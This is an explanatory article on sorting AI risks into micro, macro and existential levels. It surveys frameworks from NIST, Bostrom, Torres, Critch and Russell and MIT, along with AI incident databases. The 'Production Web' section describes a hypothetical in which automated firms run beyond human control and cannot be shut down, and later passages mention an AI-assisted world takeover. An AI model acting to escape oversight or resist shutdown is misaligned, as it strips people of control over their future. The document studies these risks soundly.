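# Sorting AI Risks by Scale: Micro, Macro and Existential Levels

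## What it means to sort AI risks by scale

Researchers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by how large the harm would be, commonly into three levels. The micro level covers harm to identifiable people or groups. The macro level covers harm to an economy, an institution or a society as a whole. The existential level covers human extinction and other losses from which humanity could never recover.

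At the micro level, suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and the system gives a woman with a sound repayment record a low score because of the neighbourhood she lives in. The bank turns her down and she cannot buy a house. At the macro level, employers across a country hand most office work to AI within a few years. Wages fall, the government collects less tax just as more people need its help, and even people who kept their jobs live in a poorer country. At the existential level, AI systems come to run so much of industry, government and defence that people can no longer direct them or switch them off. No later generation regains control, so humanity no longer decides its own future, even though everyone may still be alive.

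The evidence behind these cases is uneven. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, lists biased lending among the harms that AI has already done, and cites a public database of over 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It treats an economy destabilised by mass unemployment and a permanent loss of control as possibilities.

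### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's or something's interests, such as an injury, lost money, lost privacy or a broken right. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a legal paper on AI and society, uses a narrower definition that follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg and counts only wrongful setbacks. In the macro case above, if the employers automate lawfully and openly, it is hard to name anyone who wronged the clerks, so the damage might not count as a harm, even though the economy suffers just as much. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks from records of past incidents, defines an AI harm as any consequential damage, physical, psychological or other, to individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. This broader definition does not require wrongdoing. It suits a classification by size because the size of a loss does not depend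 on whether anyone did wrong.

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A model that can write malicious software is a hazard even if nobody has yet used it to do so. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, makes a similar distinction in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, where an "AI incident" involves actual harm and an "AI hazard" involves only potential harm.

"Risk" causes more trouble, because people use the word for at least four different things. Take the bank again. A customer who says "the risk is that they refuse me unfairly" means an event. An auditor who calls the scoring system "a risk" means the cause of that event. A manager who puts the risk at one in 200 means a probability. An economist who puts it at $1 million a year means an expected cost, which comes from multiplication. Suppose that 100,000 creditworthy people apply each year, that the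 system wrongly refuses one in 200 of them, and that each refusal costs the applicant $2,000:

100,000 × 1/200 × $2,000 = $1,000,000

Writers on AI define "risk" in different ways. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue meant to inform standards under the European Union's AI Act, acknowledges competing definitions, including one that treats risks as possible unwanted events and "risk sources" as their causes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards, takes a view closer to the economist's. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, treats risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to combine them,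 though NIST does not require it. A risk, then, is the possibility of a harm, described by how likely it is and how bad it would be.

Sorting by scale uses only the second half of that description. A fraud that is certain to take $100,000 from each of 10,000 savers has an expected cost of $1 billion, and so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of a financial collapse that would cost $1 trillion. But the fraud is a micro-level risk and the collapse is a macro-level one. Similarly, the label "existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, whether its chance is one in three or one in a billion. A good deal of confused argument about AI comes from reading a probability into the label.

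### Where the labels come from

The terms "micro" and "macro" came into discussions of AI from the social sciences. In 1933 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch distinguished micro-dynamic analysis, the study of some part of the economy, such as a single market, from macro-dynamic analysis, the study of fluctuations in the whole economy. Economists still divide their subject roughly this way. Sociologists use "micro" for face-to-face dealings between people and "macro" for classes, institutions and states.

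Bank regulators gave "micro" and "macro" a meaning closer to the one they have in discussions of risk. A "microprudential" supervisor asks whether each bank is safe, while a "macroprudential" supervisor asks whether the financial system is safe. Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in a 2000 speech that the answers can differ. A bank that has lost money may prudently sell assets to protect itself. If every bank sells at once, prices drop, losses spread, and every bank ends up weaker, although none did anything its own supervisor would fault. In a paper on systemic risk from AI, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards also trace the idea's history back to financial markets and climate change.

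The word "macro" has two meanings, both inherited from these fields. It can describe a statistic about many individuals, such as the unemployment rate, which is the number of people without work divided by the size of the workforce. It can also describe something that happens only at the level of the whole system, such as a run of panicked selling, which nobody could find by inspecting banks one at a time. Macro-level harm from AI includes both kinds.

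Unlike "micro" and "macro", "existential" comes from philosophy, where Nick Bostrom's work from 2002 onwards gave it its present use. "Micro" and "macro" describe the size of whatever suffers the harm, while "existential" adds that the loss is permanent, so the three levels do not measure quite the same thing. No standards body, treaty or single paper established them as the levels of AI risk, and authors who make similar distinctions mostly use other names.

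### Frameworks that draw similar lines

NIST groups its examples of harm under people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes damage to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety, and discrimination against a group. NIST also puts societal harm under people, so that group includes both micro and macro harms. Harm to an organisation includes disrupted business, a damaged reputation, security breaches and lost money. Ecosystems include man-made networks as well as the natural environment. Vice's news report on the framework's release, *AI Could ‘Harm the Global Financial System, Supply Chain’*, highlighted its warning about global finance and supply chains. The agency is now revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

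Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. A biased facial recognition system can wrong one person, wrong all the people of colour whom the police scan with it, and damage the interest in equal treatment that everyone in the society shares. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of what they call societal-scale risks, Critch and Russell (2023) use only two levels, the individual and the whole society. Grey and Segerie come closest to the micro, macro and existential levels. Their categories are individual and local risks, catastrophic risks, and existential risks. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery.

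| Framework | Nearest to micro | Nearest to macro | Nearest to existential |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Harm to individuals and groups; harm to most organisations | Societal harm; harm to ecosystems such as global finance | No such level |
| Smuha | Individual harm; collective harm | Societal harm | No such level |
| Critch and Russell | Harm to individual persons | Societal-scale harm | No separate level: extinction counts as societal-scale |
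| Grey and Segerie | Individual and local risks | Catastrophic risks | Existential risks |

The matches are loose. NIST has no existential level, but its framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage those risks. It does not specify how large a catastrophe has to be. Grey and Segerie, whose framework is the only one of the four with a catastrophic level, set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population. This leaves a gap between local and catastrophic harm. A ruined labour market in a country of 60 million people would be far too big to call local, but it would affect less than one per cent of humanity. Their own examples of catastrophe include a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, so they do not seem to apply the threshold strictly. "Macro"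 is a better name for the band because it includes national disasters as well as worldwide ones.

The definitions in the table also differ on how to classify many small harms. Critch and Russell say that harm to individuals and groups becomes societal-scale once it is widespread enough. Smuha would call this collective harm, however many people it reaches, and keeps "societal" for damage to something that a society's members share. A million unfair loan refusals are therefore a macro-level harm for Critch and Russell because of their number, but for Smuha only if they also damage a shared interest, such as living in a society that treats people equally. The broad definition of the macro level includes widespread harm to individuals, as Critch and Russell do, as well as what Smuha calls societal harm.

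*Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough* (Wang and Blok, 2025) separates problems in individual AI products from problems in the wider structures around them. This resembles sorting by scale, but it classifies problems by where they lie rather than by how much harm they do. An unjust structure can harm one person, and a single faulty product can harm a whole country if enough people depend on it.

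The reason to sort AI risks by scale is mostly practical. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, separates individuals, organisations and systems because the setting of a harm changes how people experience it, whom they blame and what they can do about it. The woman the bank refused can complain, appeal or sue. Nobody can file a complaint on behalf of an economy, and after an existential loss nobody would be able to put things right.

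### Sorting by cause and by domain

Size is only one way to classify risks, and for many purposes it is not the most useful. Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do. They point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but provide no useful information.

Sorting AI risks by cause helps to find where to intervene, since a law against fraud, for example, will not fix a badly specified goal in an AI system. Grey and Segerie sort risks separately by severity and by cause, and they use three causes. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing something other than what people intended. Systemic effects arise when AI spreads through an economy or a political system and produces results that no single actor wanted. Australia's Department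 of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists three similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as those to the labour market.

The word "systemic" can describe a risk's size or its cause. Bank regulators call a risk systemic when it threatens the whole system, while in a list of causes the word describes how the harm starts. Large-scale risks often have systemic causes, but a systemic cause can produce a small harm, and one malicious person with an engineered virus could produce an enormous one.

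The largest attempt to put such lists in order is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The fourth version of the database, announced in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025), added nine of those frameworks and about 200 of the risks. The team found that authors used the same name for different risks. "Privacy", for instance, could mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government watches its citizens.

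*The AI risk repository* uses two classifications because one could not cover everything. The causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, when a system goes into use. The journal version attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and places 62% after deployment and 13% before. These percentages are shares of the risks that authors have written about and do not measure how often anything goes wrong.

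The domain taxonomy sorts by subject instead. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. Multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, appeared in 7% of frameworks.

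Neither taxonomy sorts risks into micro, macro and existential levels. Slattery and colleagues could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and a single domain can include harms of very different sizes. Under misinformation, for example, the repository lists both false statements that mislead a user, and may lead to physical or financial harm, and the loss of a shared sense of reality across a society. An entry can also make the scale of a harm clear without identifying its cause. The team found "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to classify by cause because it describes a macro-level harm but does not indicate who or what would bring it about.

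### One cause at three levels

Critch and Russell's "Production Web" story follows one cause through all the levels. Software companies develop a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and firms in almost every industry replace managers with it, sometimes even chief executives. Losing their jobs is a micro-level harm to these managers, and a fairly mild one, since most receive generous severance pay.

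Other jobs follow. Firms that keep human workers cannot match the prices of fully automated rivals, so almost every company automates or closes. The change is now macro-level, although much of it is welcome, because goods get cheaper and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. The automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can run without outside input.

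From that point they have no commercial reason to look after people. Auditors cannot follow what the firms are doing, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well protected, and too necessary for basic needs, to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short. Humanity dies out in the worst version, while in the best, people manage a shutdown that causes decades of hardship, which would be catastrophic but not existential.

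Critch and Russell, who sort risks by cause, put all of this under "diffusion of responsibility", their name for harm that no one in particular is responsible for creating. The story is fictional. They use it to illustrate how such harm could happen and don't estimate how likely it is. They also give a real example of the general mechanism, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash is therefore a precedent for automated systems causing macro-level harm that nobody designed, but there is no precedent yet for people trying to stop such harm and being unable to.

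## Scope, severity and permanence as sorting criteria

Sorting risks by scale depends mainly on how many people a harm reaches and how badly it affects them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called these criteria scope and intensity and combined them in a six-cell grid that covers risks from car theft to human extinction.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
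| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

An endurable harm can be enormous, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm destroys its victims or permanently cripples them.

In the personal row, the owner of a stolen car can buy another, while a fatal crash ends the victim's life. Bostrom also counts permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal, because both prevent a person from living the life they wanted. In the local row, a country in recession usually returns to growth, but a people wiped out by genocide does not come back. In the global row, ozone depletion threatened everyone, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. The global, terminal cell contains human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

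Bostrom's "endurable" column includes severe harms, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The same event can also belong in more than one cell, since the harm would be local and terminal for a minority that such an empire exterminated.

The rows match the micro, macro and existential levels only roughly. Everything in the personal row is micro-level and only the last cell is existential, but "local" covers anything from a village to a nation, so it includes both micro and macro harms. A micro-level harm can also be as bad as any harm gets for the person who suffers it. Among micro-level harms, a refused loan is endurable, but the harm is terminal if a court jails an innocent man for life because a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong photograph.

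### The later versions of the grid

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, added a column for "imperceptible" harms, which people barely notice, such as the loss of one hair, the congestion from one extra car, or global warming of 0.001 °C. The grid can therefore include harms that reach everyone on Earth but hardly matter.

The 2008 grid also added a "trans-generational" row for harms that affect everyone alive and all possible future generations. According to the philosopher Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the row was added because of ageing. Ageing kills people in every country, which makes it global and terminal. Under the 2002 rules it would therefore be an existential risk, although humanity has always lived with it. The new grid puts ageing in the global row with a question mark beside it and moves human extinction to the trans-generational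 row above.

Bostrom and Cirkovic used the term "global catastrophic risks" for the upper right of this grid, where harms are at least global in scope and at least endurable in severity. A disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, and one that killed 10,000 or cost $10 billion would not. They deliberately left the threshold between those figures vague.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom then separated long disasters from permanent ones. He redefined "trans-generational" as lasting many generations and added a "pan-generational" row for harms to all, or almost all, future generations. A 300-year world tyranny would be trans-generational because it would ruin the lives of perhaps ten generations and then end. If nobody ever overthrew it, it would be pan-generational, and therefore existential. He moved ageing to the trans-generational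 row, presumably because a medical breakthrough could still spare later generations.

Torres points out that if "permanent" means literally for ever, a collapse that crippled civilisation for millions of years would not be existential if civilisation eventually recovered. Bostrom's wording, "almost all", allows for a few generations to escape.

The 2013 version renamed "intensity" to "severity" and replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which covers both death and a permanent, drastic drop in quality of life. Grey and Segerie reproduce this version.

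### Torres's objections

Torres's main objection is that the scope axis mixes space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm spreads, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. Putting all four on one axis implies that only worldwide harms can outlast a generation. Torres's counterexample is a heritable mutation in someone's egg or sperm cells. It begins with one person and can continue through their descendants indefinitely, so it is both personal and trans-generational, and the grid has no cell for it. The 2013 version has the same gap because its extra row lies on the same axis.

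Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, also criticised the severity axis. "Terminal" sounds like the end, but the 2008 definition included a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life, which people can endure, so "endurable" and "terminal" are not true alternatives. For example, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as terminal even if all its subjects lived to old age. Bostrom had already removed most of this difficulty in 2013 by replacing "terminal" with "crushing", since a crushed population may still be alive.

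Torres adds that the 2008 definition of existential risk requires permanence twice, in "terminal" and in "trans-generational". This complaint is weaker, because the two words can refer to different spans of time. A life sentence, for example, is permanent for the prisoner but does not pass to the next generation.

Torres's last objection is that "imperceptible" is a mild case of "endurable", not a separate category, since people obviously endure a harm they barely notice. This is logically right, but the column is still useful because harms too small to notice can add up. For example, 50,000 extra cars can bring a city to a halt, even though no driver would notice the addition of just one.

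### Testing a grid with three axes

Torres's repair splits scope in two. Spatial scope is the number of people a harm affects at one moment, and temporal scope is the number it affects over a stretch of time. A "generational" harm passes within one or a few generations, while a "trans-generational" one is more or less permanent. "Terminal" takes its dictionary meaning, so it covers only death and extinction, and "imperceptible" disappears. Three kinds of spatial scope, two of temporal scope and two of intensity give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 types of risk. Torres's own examples fill several of them:

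| Case | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer that the patient survives | Personal | Generational | Endurable |
| Heritable mutation that carriers survive | Personal | Trans-generational | Endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy (2012) | Local | Generational | Endurable |
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal |
| Permanent world dictatorship | Global | Trans-generational | Endurable |
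| Engineered pandemic that ends humanity | Global | Trans-generational | Terminal |

In the earlier article, only the combination in the last row counts as existential. Torres then extended the term to the worst cases in the row above, because a permanent tyranny could close off humanity's future as completely as extinction would.

The repair works fairly well for the mutation. Suppose each child of a carrier has an even chance of inheriting it. If every carrier has two children, one inherits it on average, and the mutation passes down the family roughly one person at a time. It is then personal at any given moment and trans-generational over the centuries, as Torres says. But if every carrier has four children, the expected number of carriers doubles with each generation and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten generations, by which time the harm is local. Spatial scope can change over time, so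 anyone using these axes has to say which moment they mean.

Ageing is harder to classify. Torres calls it generational, which keeps it out of the existential category. Yet ageing has affected every generation so far, just as the mutation affects one descendant after another, so it is trans-generational in the ordinary sense of temporal scope. Torres answers that the distinction works differently at the global scale, where a generational harm affects the individual members of a species and a trans-generational harm affects the species itself. This classifies ageing correctly, but only by changing what the axis measures.

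The difficulty goes back to the original grid, in which Bostrom (2002) first defined intensity as how badly a harm affects each individual in a group, and then applied it to the group as a whole. Ageing is terminal for each individual but endurable for the human population, because people keep having children. Adding axes does not remove this ambiguity, and it is better to specify whether the harm falls on each person separately or on humanity as a whole. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, come close to this when they describe the extinction or ruin of humanity as both total and irreversible.

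### Why probability decides priority but not level

Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension, separate from the grid. A fraud and a financial collapse can have the same expected cost and still belong to different levels. The same is true of three imaginary risks that each have 1,000 expected deaths a year. In the first, errors by medical AI systems are certain to kill 1,000 patients a year across hospitals worldwide. In the second, there is a 10% chance each year that an AI failure shuts down one country's power grid in midwinter and kills 10,000 people. In the third, there is a 1 in 8 million chance each year that someone uses AI to design a virus that kills all 8 billion people on Earth.

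1,000 × 1 = 1,000

10,000 × 1/10 = 1,000

8,000,000,000 × 1/8,000,000 = 1,000

The medical errors are a micro-level risk because each one harms a patient and a family while health systems keep working. The blackout is a macro-level risk because it disables something a whole society depends on, and the virus is an existential risk.

Risk analysts often record more than a risk's expected toll. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes describing a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) similarly describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes. Priorities depend on the likelihood, the consequences and how much anyone can do about the risk.

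Suppose that $10 million a year would halve any one of the three risks. A government that counted only expected deaths would have no reason to prefer one over another, since each choice would prevent 500. If scientists then discovered that the chance of the virus was really 1 in 80,000, its expected toll would rise to 100,000 and it would become the obvious priority. Its level would stay the same. (Counting only deaths also leaves out the generations who would never live, which is the main reason some philosophers put existential risks first at almost any probability.)

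A risk can keep its level even if it turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this could not have happened, but Bostrom still classes it as an existential risk at the time, because people had to act on what they knew then.

Permanence complicates the sorting because nobody may know whether a loss is permanent until long afterwards. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, people living under the new regime could not be certain one had happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected loss instead.

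Suppose the regime has an 80% chance of lasting forever, and would destroy 95% of that value if it lasted and almost none if it fell. The expected loss is about 0.8 × 95% = 76%. Greaves suggests either 50% or 90% as the threshold for a "large fraction". The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one, and a large enough change in the regime's chance of lasting would change that classification.

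It is simpler to sort the takeover as two possible outcomes. A dictatorship that falls after 30 years is a macro-level harm, and one that never falls is existential. The probabilities of 20% and 80% then affect how much attention each outcome deserves, but not its level.

### Intent, speed, reach and directness

Other criteria describe how a harm comes about or spreads. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven, which the table applies to a biological attack. In Chin's scenario, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, and a malicious user uses it to design, produce and release a dangerous agent.

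| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | AI succeeding at something dangerous or failing at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both as the source | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events or feedback loops and cascades | Linear |
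| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved in the activity or to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

The entry for reach is odd, since an epidemic would kill many people who had nothing to do with the attack. Reach in this sense differs from scope, because a harm that spills over onto bystanders can affect one of them or a billion.

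None of the seven dimensions determines the level. Chin's historical precedent for the biological attack is the 2001 anthrax mailings in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. They did not involve modern AI, but a similar attack with AI's help could be classified the same way on all seven dimensions as an engineered pandemic that killed millions. Chin does not try to assign severity. The dimensions are more useful for choosing countermeasures. For example, because the attack is intentional, a developer can verify its customers' identities, and because it depends on a capable model, the developer can test for dangerous capabilities before release.

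Sorting harms by how direct they are can reveal some that an analyst might otherwise miss. In one of Chin's examples, AI causes mass unemployment, a first-order effect, and the unemployment causes political instability, a second-order effect. The indirect harm could be larger than the direct one, so the two need to be sorted separately.

Speed mostly affects how much time people have to respond. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks, but either would be existential if people could never regain control. Chin also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both how fast a harm develops and how hard it is to reverse. Of these additional criteria, reversibility bears most directly on a risk's level.

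### A procedure for sorting a risk

Sorting a risk starts with describing one specific outcome and assuming it has already happened, so that its probability doesn't affect the classification. The next step is to ask four questions about that outcome.

1. Who or what suffers the harm? Harm to particular people or groups is provisionally micro-level. Harm to an economy, an institution or a society is provisionally macro-level.
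2. How badly do they suffer? Only a drastic loss can be existential. The disappearance of one species of beetle is permanent and worldwide, but it would not ruin humanity's future. A numerical scale can help with this question, although the top grade of the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both a million deaths and a threat to humanity's existence.
3. Does the harm exceed the sum of its parts? If it does, because it also damages something that people share, it is at least macro-level. If it does not, it stays at the micro level unless the individual losses are numerous enough to set back a whole economy or society.
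4. Is recovery possible? This question has to be about humanity as a whole, since many micro-level harms are permanent for their victims. If humanity could never recover from a drastic loss, the risk is existential.

Suppose criminals use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives and trick 500 pensioners out of $20,000 each. Some victims may lose everything they have, but the harm is micro-level because it falls on identifiable people and the total of $10 million is the sum of their losses. Now suppose the fraud becomes so common that people across the country stop believing any phone call. Patients ignore calls from their doctors, and customers ignore genuine warnings from their banks. The harm is now macro-level because it also reaches people whom no criminal ever called. It is not existential, because banks and phone companies could introduce better ways to verify callers, and trust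 could return.

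## Micro-level risks to individuals and groups

Micro-level harm falls on particular people or groups, and pensioners who lose money to cloned-voice scams are typical victims. It includes physical injury, psychological harm, fraud, loss of privacy, discrimination, sexual-image abuse and wrongful decisions by companies or officials. The table gives one recent case of each. The privacy case comes from the home page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI. The others come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists the database's new entries for May to July 2026.

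| Type of harm | Reported case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | A Hellobike robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city suspended the service | December 2025 |
| Psychological harm | A web developer in Montreal died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT in which OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene | July 2025 |
| Fraud | A woman in Guelph, Ontario, lost $14,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that apparently used an AI fake of the YouTube star MrBeast | May 2026 |
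| Privacy loss | Radiology researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York reportedly used patient data in AI tools without authorisation | Discovered September 2026 |
| Discrimination | Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly selected a disproportionate number of employees on protected leave | May 2026 |
| Sexual-image abuse | School students in Tasmania reportedly used AI to make pornographic images of female classmates | April 2026 |
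| Wrongful decision | Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images | July 2026 |

The entries summarise public reports, so some details may turn out to be wrong.

"Micro" describes the scope of a harm, and a micro-level harm can be fatal, as in Montreal, or even kill many people at once. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved an algorithmic system and killed 346 people. The crashes harmed particular passengers, crew members and families terribly, but they did not disable a country or an economy.

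### How an incident becomes a record

In their paper, Hoffmann and Frase introduce the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They developed it while classifying about 100 incidents from the database. The Guelph fraud illustrates each of the framework's four required elements.

1. **An AI system.** Hoffmann and Frase let each user of the framework decide what counts as AI. In Guelph it would be the software that generated the fake.
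2. **An affected entity.** This can be a person, a group, a company, a place or a thing. Here it is the woman who lost the money.
3. **A harm that happened or could have happened.** She lost $14,000.
4. **A direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour.** AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred without it. If the scammers had edited an old clip by hand, the woman would still be a victim of fraud, but the fraud would not be an AI harm.

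The link between the AI and the harm is often the hardest element to establish. Hoffmann and Frase do not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi as an AI harm. The train used AI, but it crashed because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the software in Uber's self-driving car struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim too late. Harms also count when the AI works as its user intends, as with pornographic fakes.

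The next step is to classify the harm as tangible or intangible. Tangible harms are those an outsider can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or an empty bank account. Intangible harms include distress, a damaged reputation and unequal treatment. One incident can cause both kinds, as when a fraud victim loses money and feels humiliated.

People agree less often about intangible harms. In October 2020, a Scottish football club was using an AI camera that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

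The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light because of the angle of the sun. If it hits a pedestrian, the incident is a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a "near-miss". If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", because the same fault could injure someone another day. The OECD would call a harm issue a hazard. When CSET's team classified incidents from the database, it made these distinctions only for tangible harms, because news reports rarely contained enough detail to make them for intangible ones.

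Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread for later work, so a completed record identifies a harm but not its level. Their framework can also record harm to infrastructure or democratic norms, which may be macro-level, so anyone sorting the records by scale still has to work out how far each harm reached.

### What the incident database contains

The AI Incident Database is a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and editors also search for incidents themselves. They group reports of the same event under one number. The database held just over 540 incidents in June 2023. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached Incident 1828, though the exact total may differ slightly.

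New entries have come faster during 2026. The database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July. Atherton sorted the May to July incidents into ten groups.

| Group | New incidents, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
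| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse with synthetic images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns against reading these counts as measures of how often each harm occurs. In the political group, for example, 14 of the 25 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local news. A similar search in another country might have found just as many. Such searches also partly explain the database's faster growth, since many of the new entries describe older events.

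According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99% of the reports in the database in March 2023 were in English, so it probably missed many incidents outside English-speaking countries. They also expected it to contain too many newsworthy harms and too few failures that developers caught before release.

Counts from different databases are hard to compare. The OECD's incident monitor lists about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times as many as another database, but it draws on a large news database and includes hazards as well as incidents. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention.

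Many harms are never recorded in any database. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, point out that companies have little incentive to report problems that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity, while members of the public often do not know enough to report them. One of Atherton's entries describes an allegation that hiring tools made by Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants, and applicants cannot complain about an unfair score if they do not know it exists.

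### Rating incidents with a language model

CSET's researchers classified nearly 300 incidents by hand between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now does similar work automatically, using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to read the reports on each incident and rate the harm. The tracker had classified 1,600 incidents by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

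The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 categories of harm. Ten are based on CSET's work: physical health and safety, financial loss, property, infrastructure, the environment, harmful content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The MIT team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The model assigns each category one of five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

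A voice-cloning fraud might be rated serious for financial loss, moderate for psychological harm and negligible for environmental harm. Because one incident can count in several categories, adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once. The "negligible" rating also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

The amount of harm varies greatly by category. In an earlier version of the Tracker, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to AI systems that were not capable or reliable enough fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents.

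The reliability of the ratings is uncertain. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents in the ten categories that existed then, for a total of 100 ratings each. Their agreement was only 0.31, which is conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The statistic counts a disagreement of three levels nine times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

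The two experts then discussed their differences and settled on a joint rating for each case. Several language models agreed with these joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the bar was low. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because a rating two people have discussed is probably less erratic than one person's first attempt. The pilot covered only ten incidents, too few to show how the models would do on the whole database.

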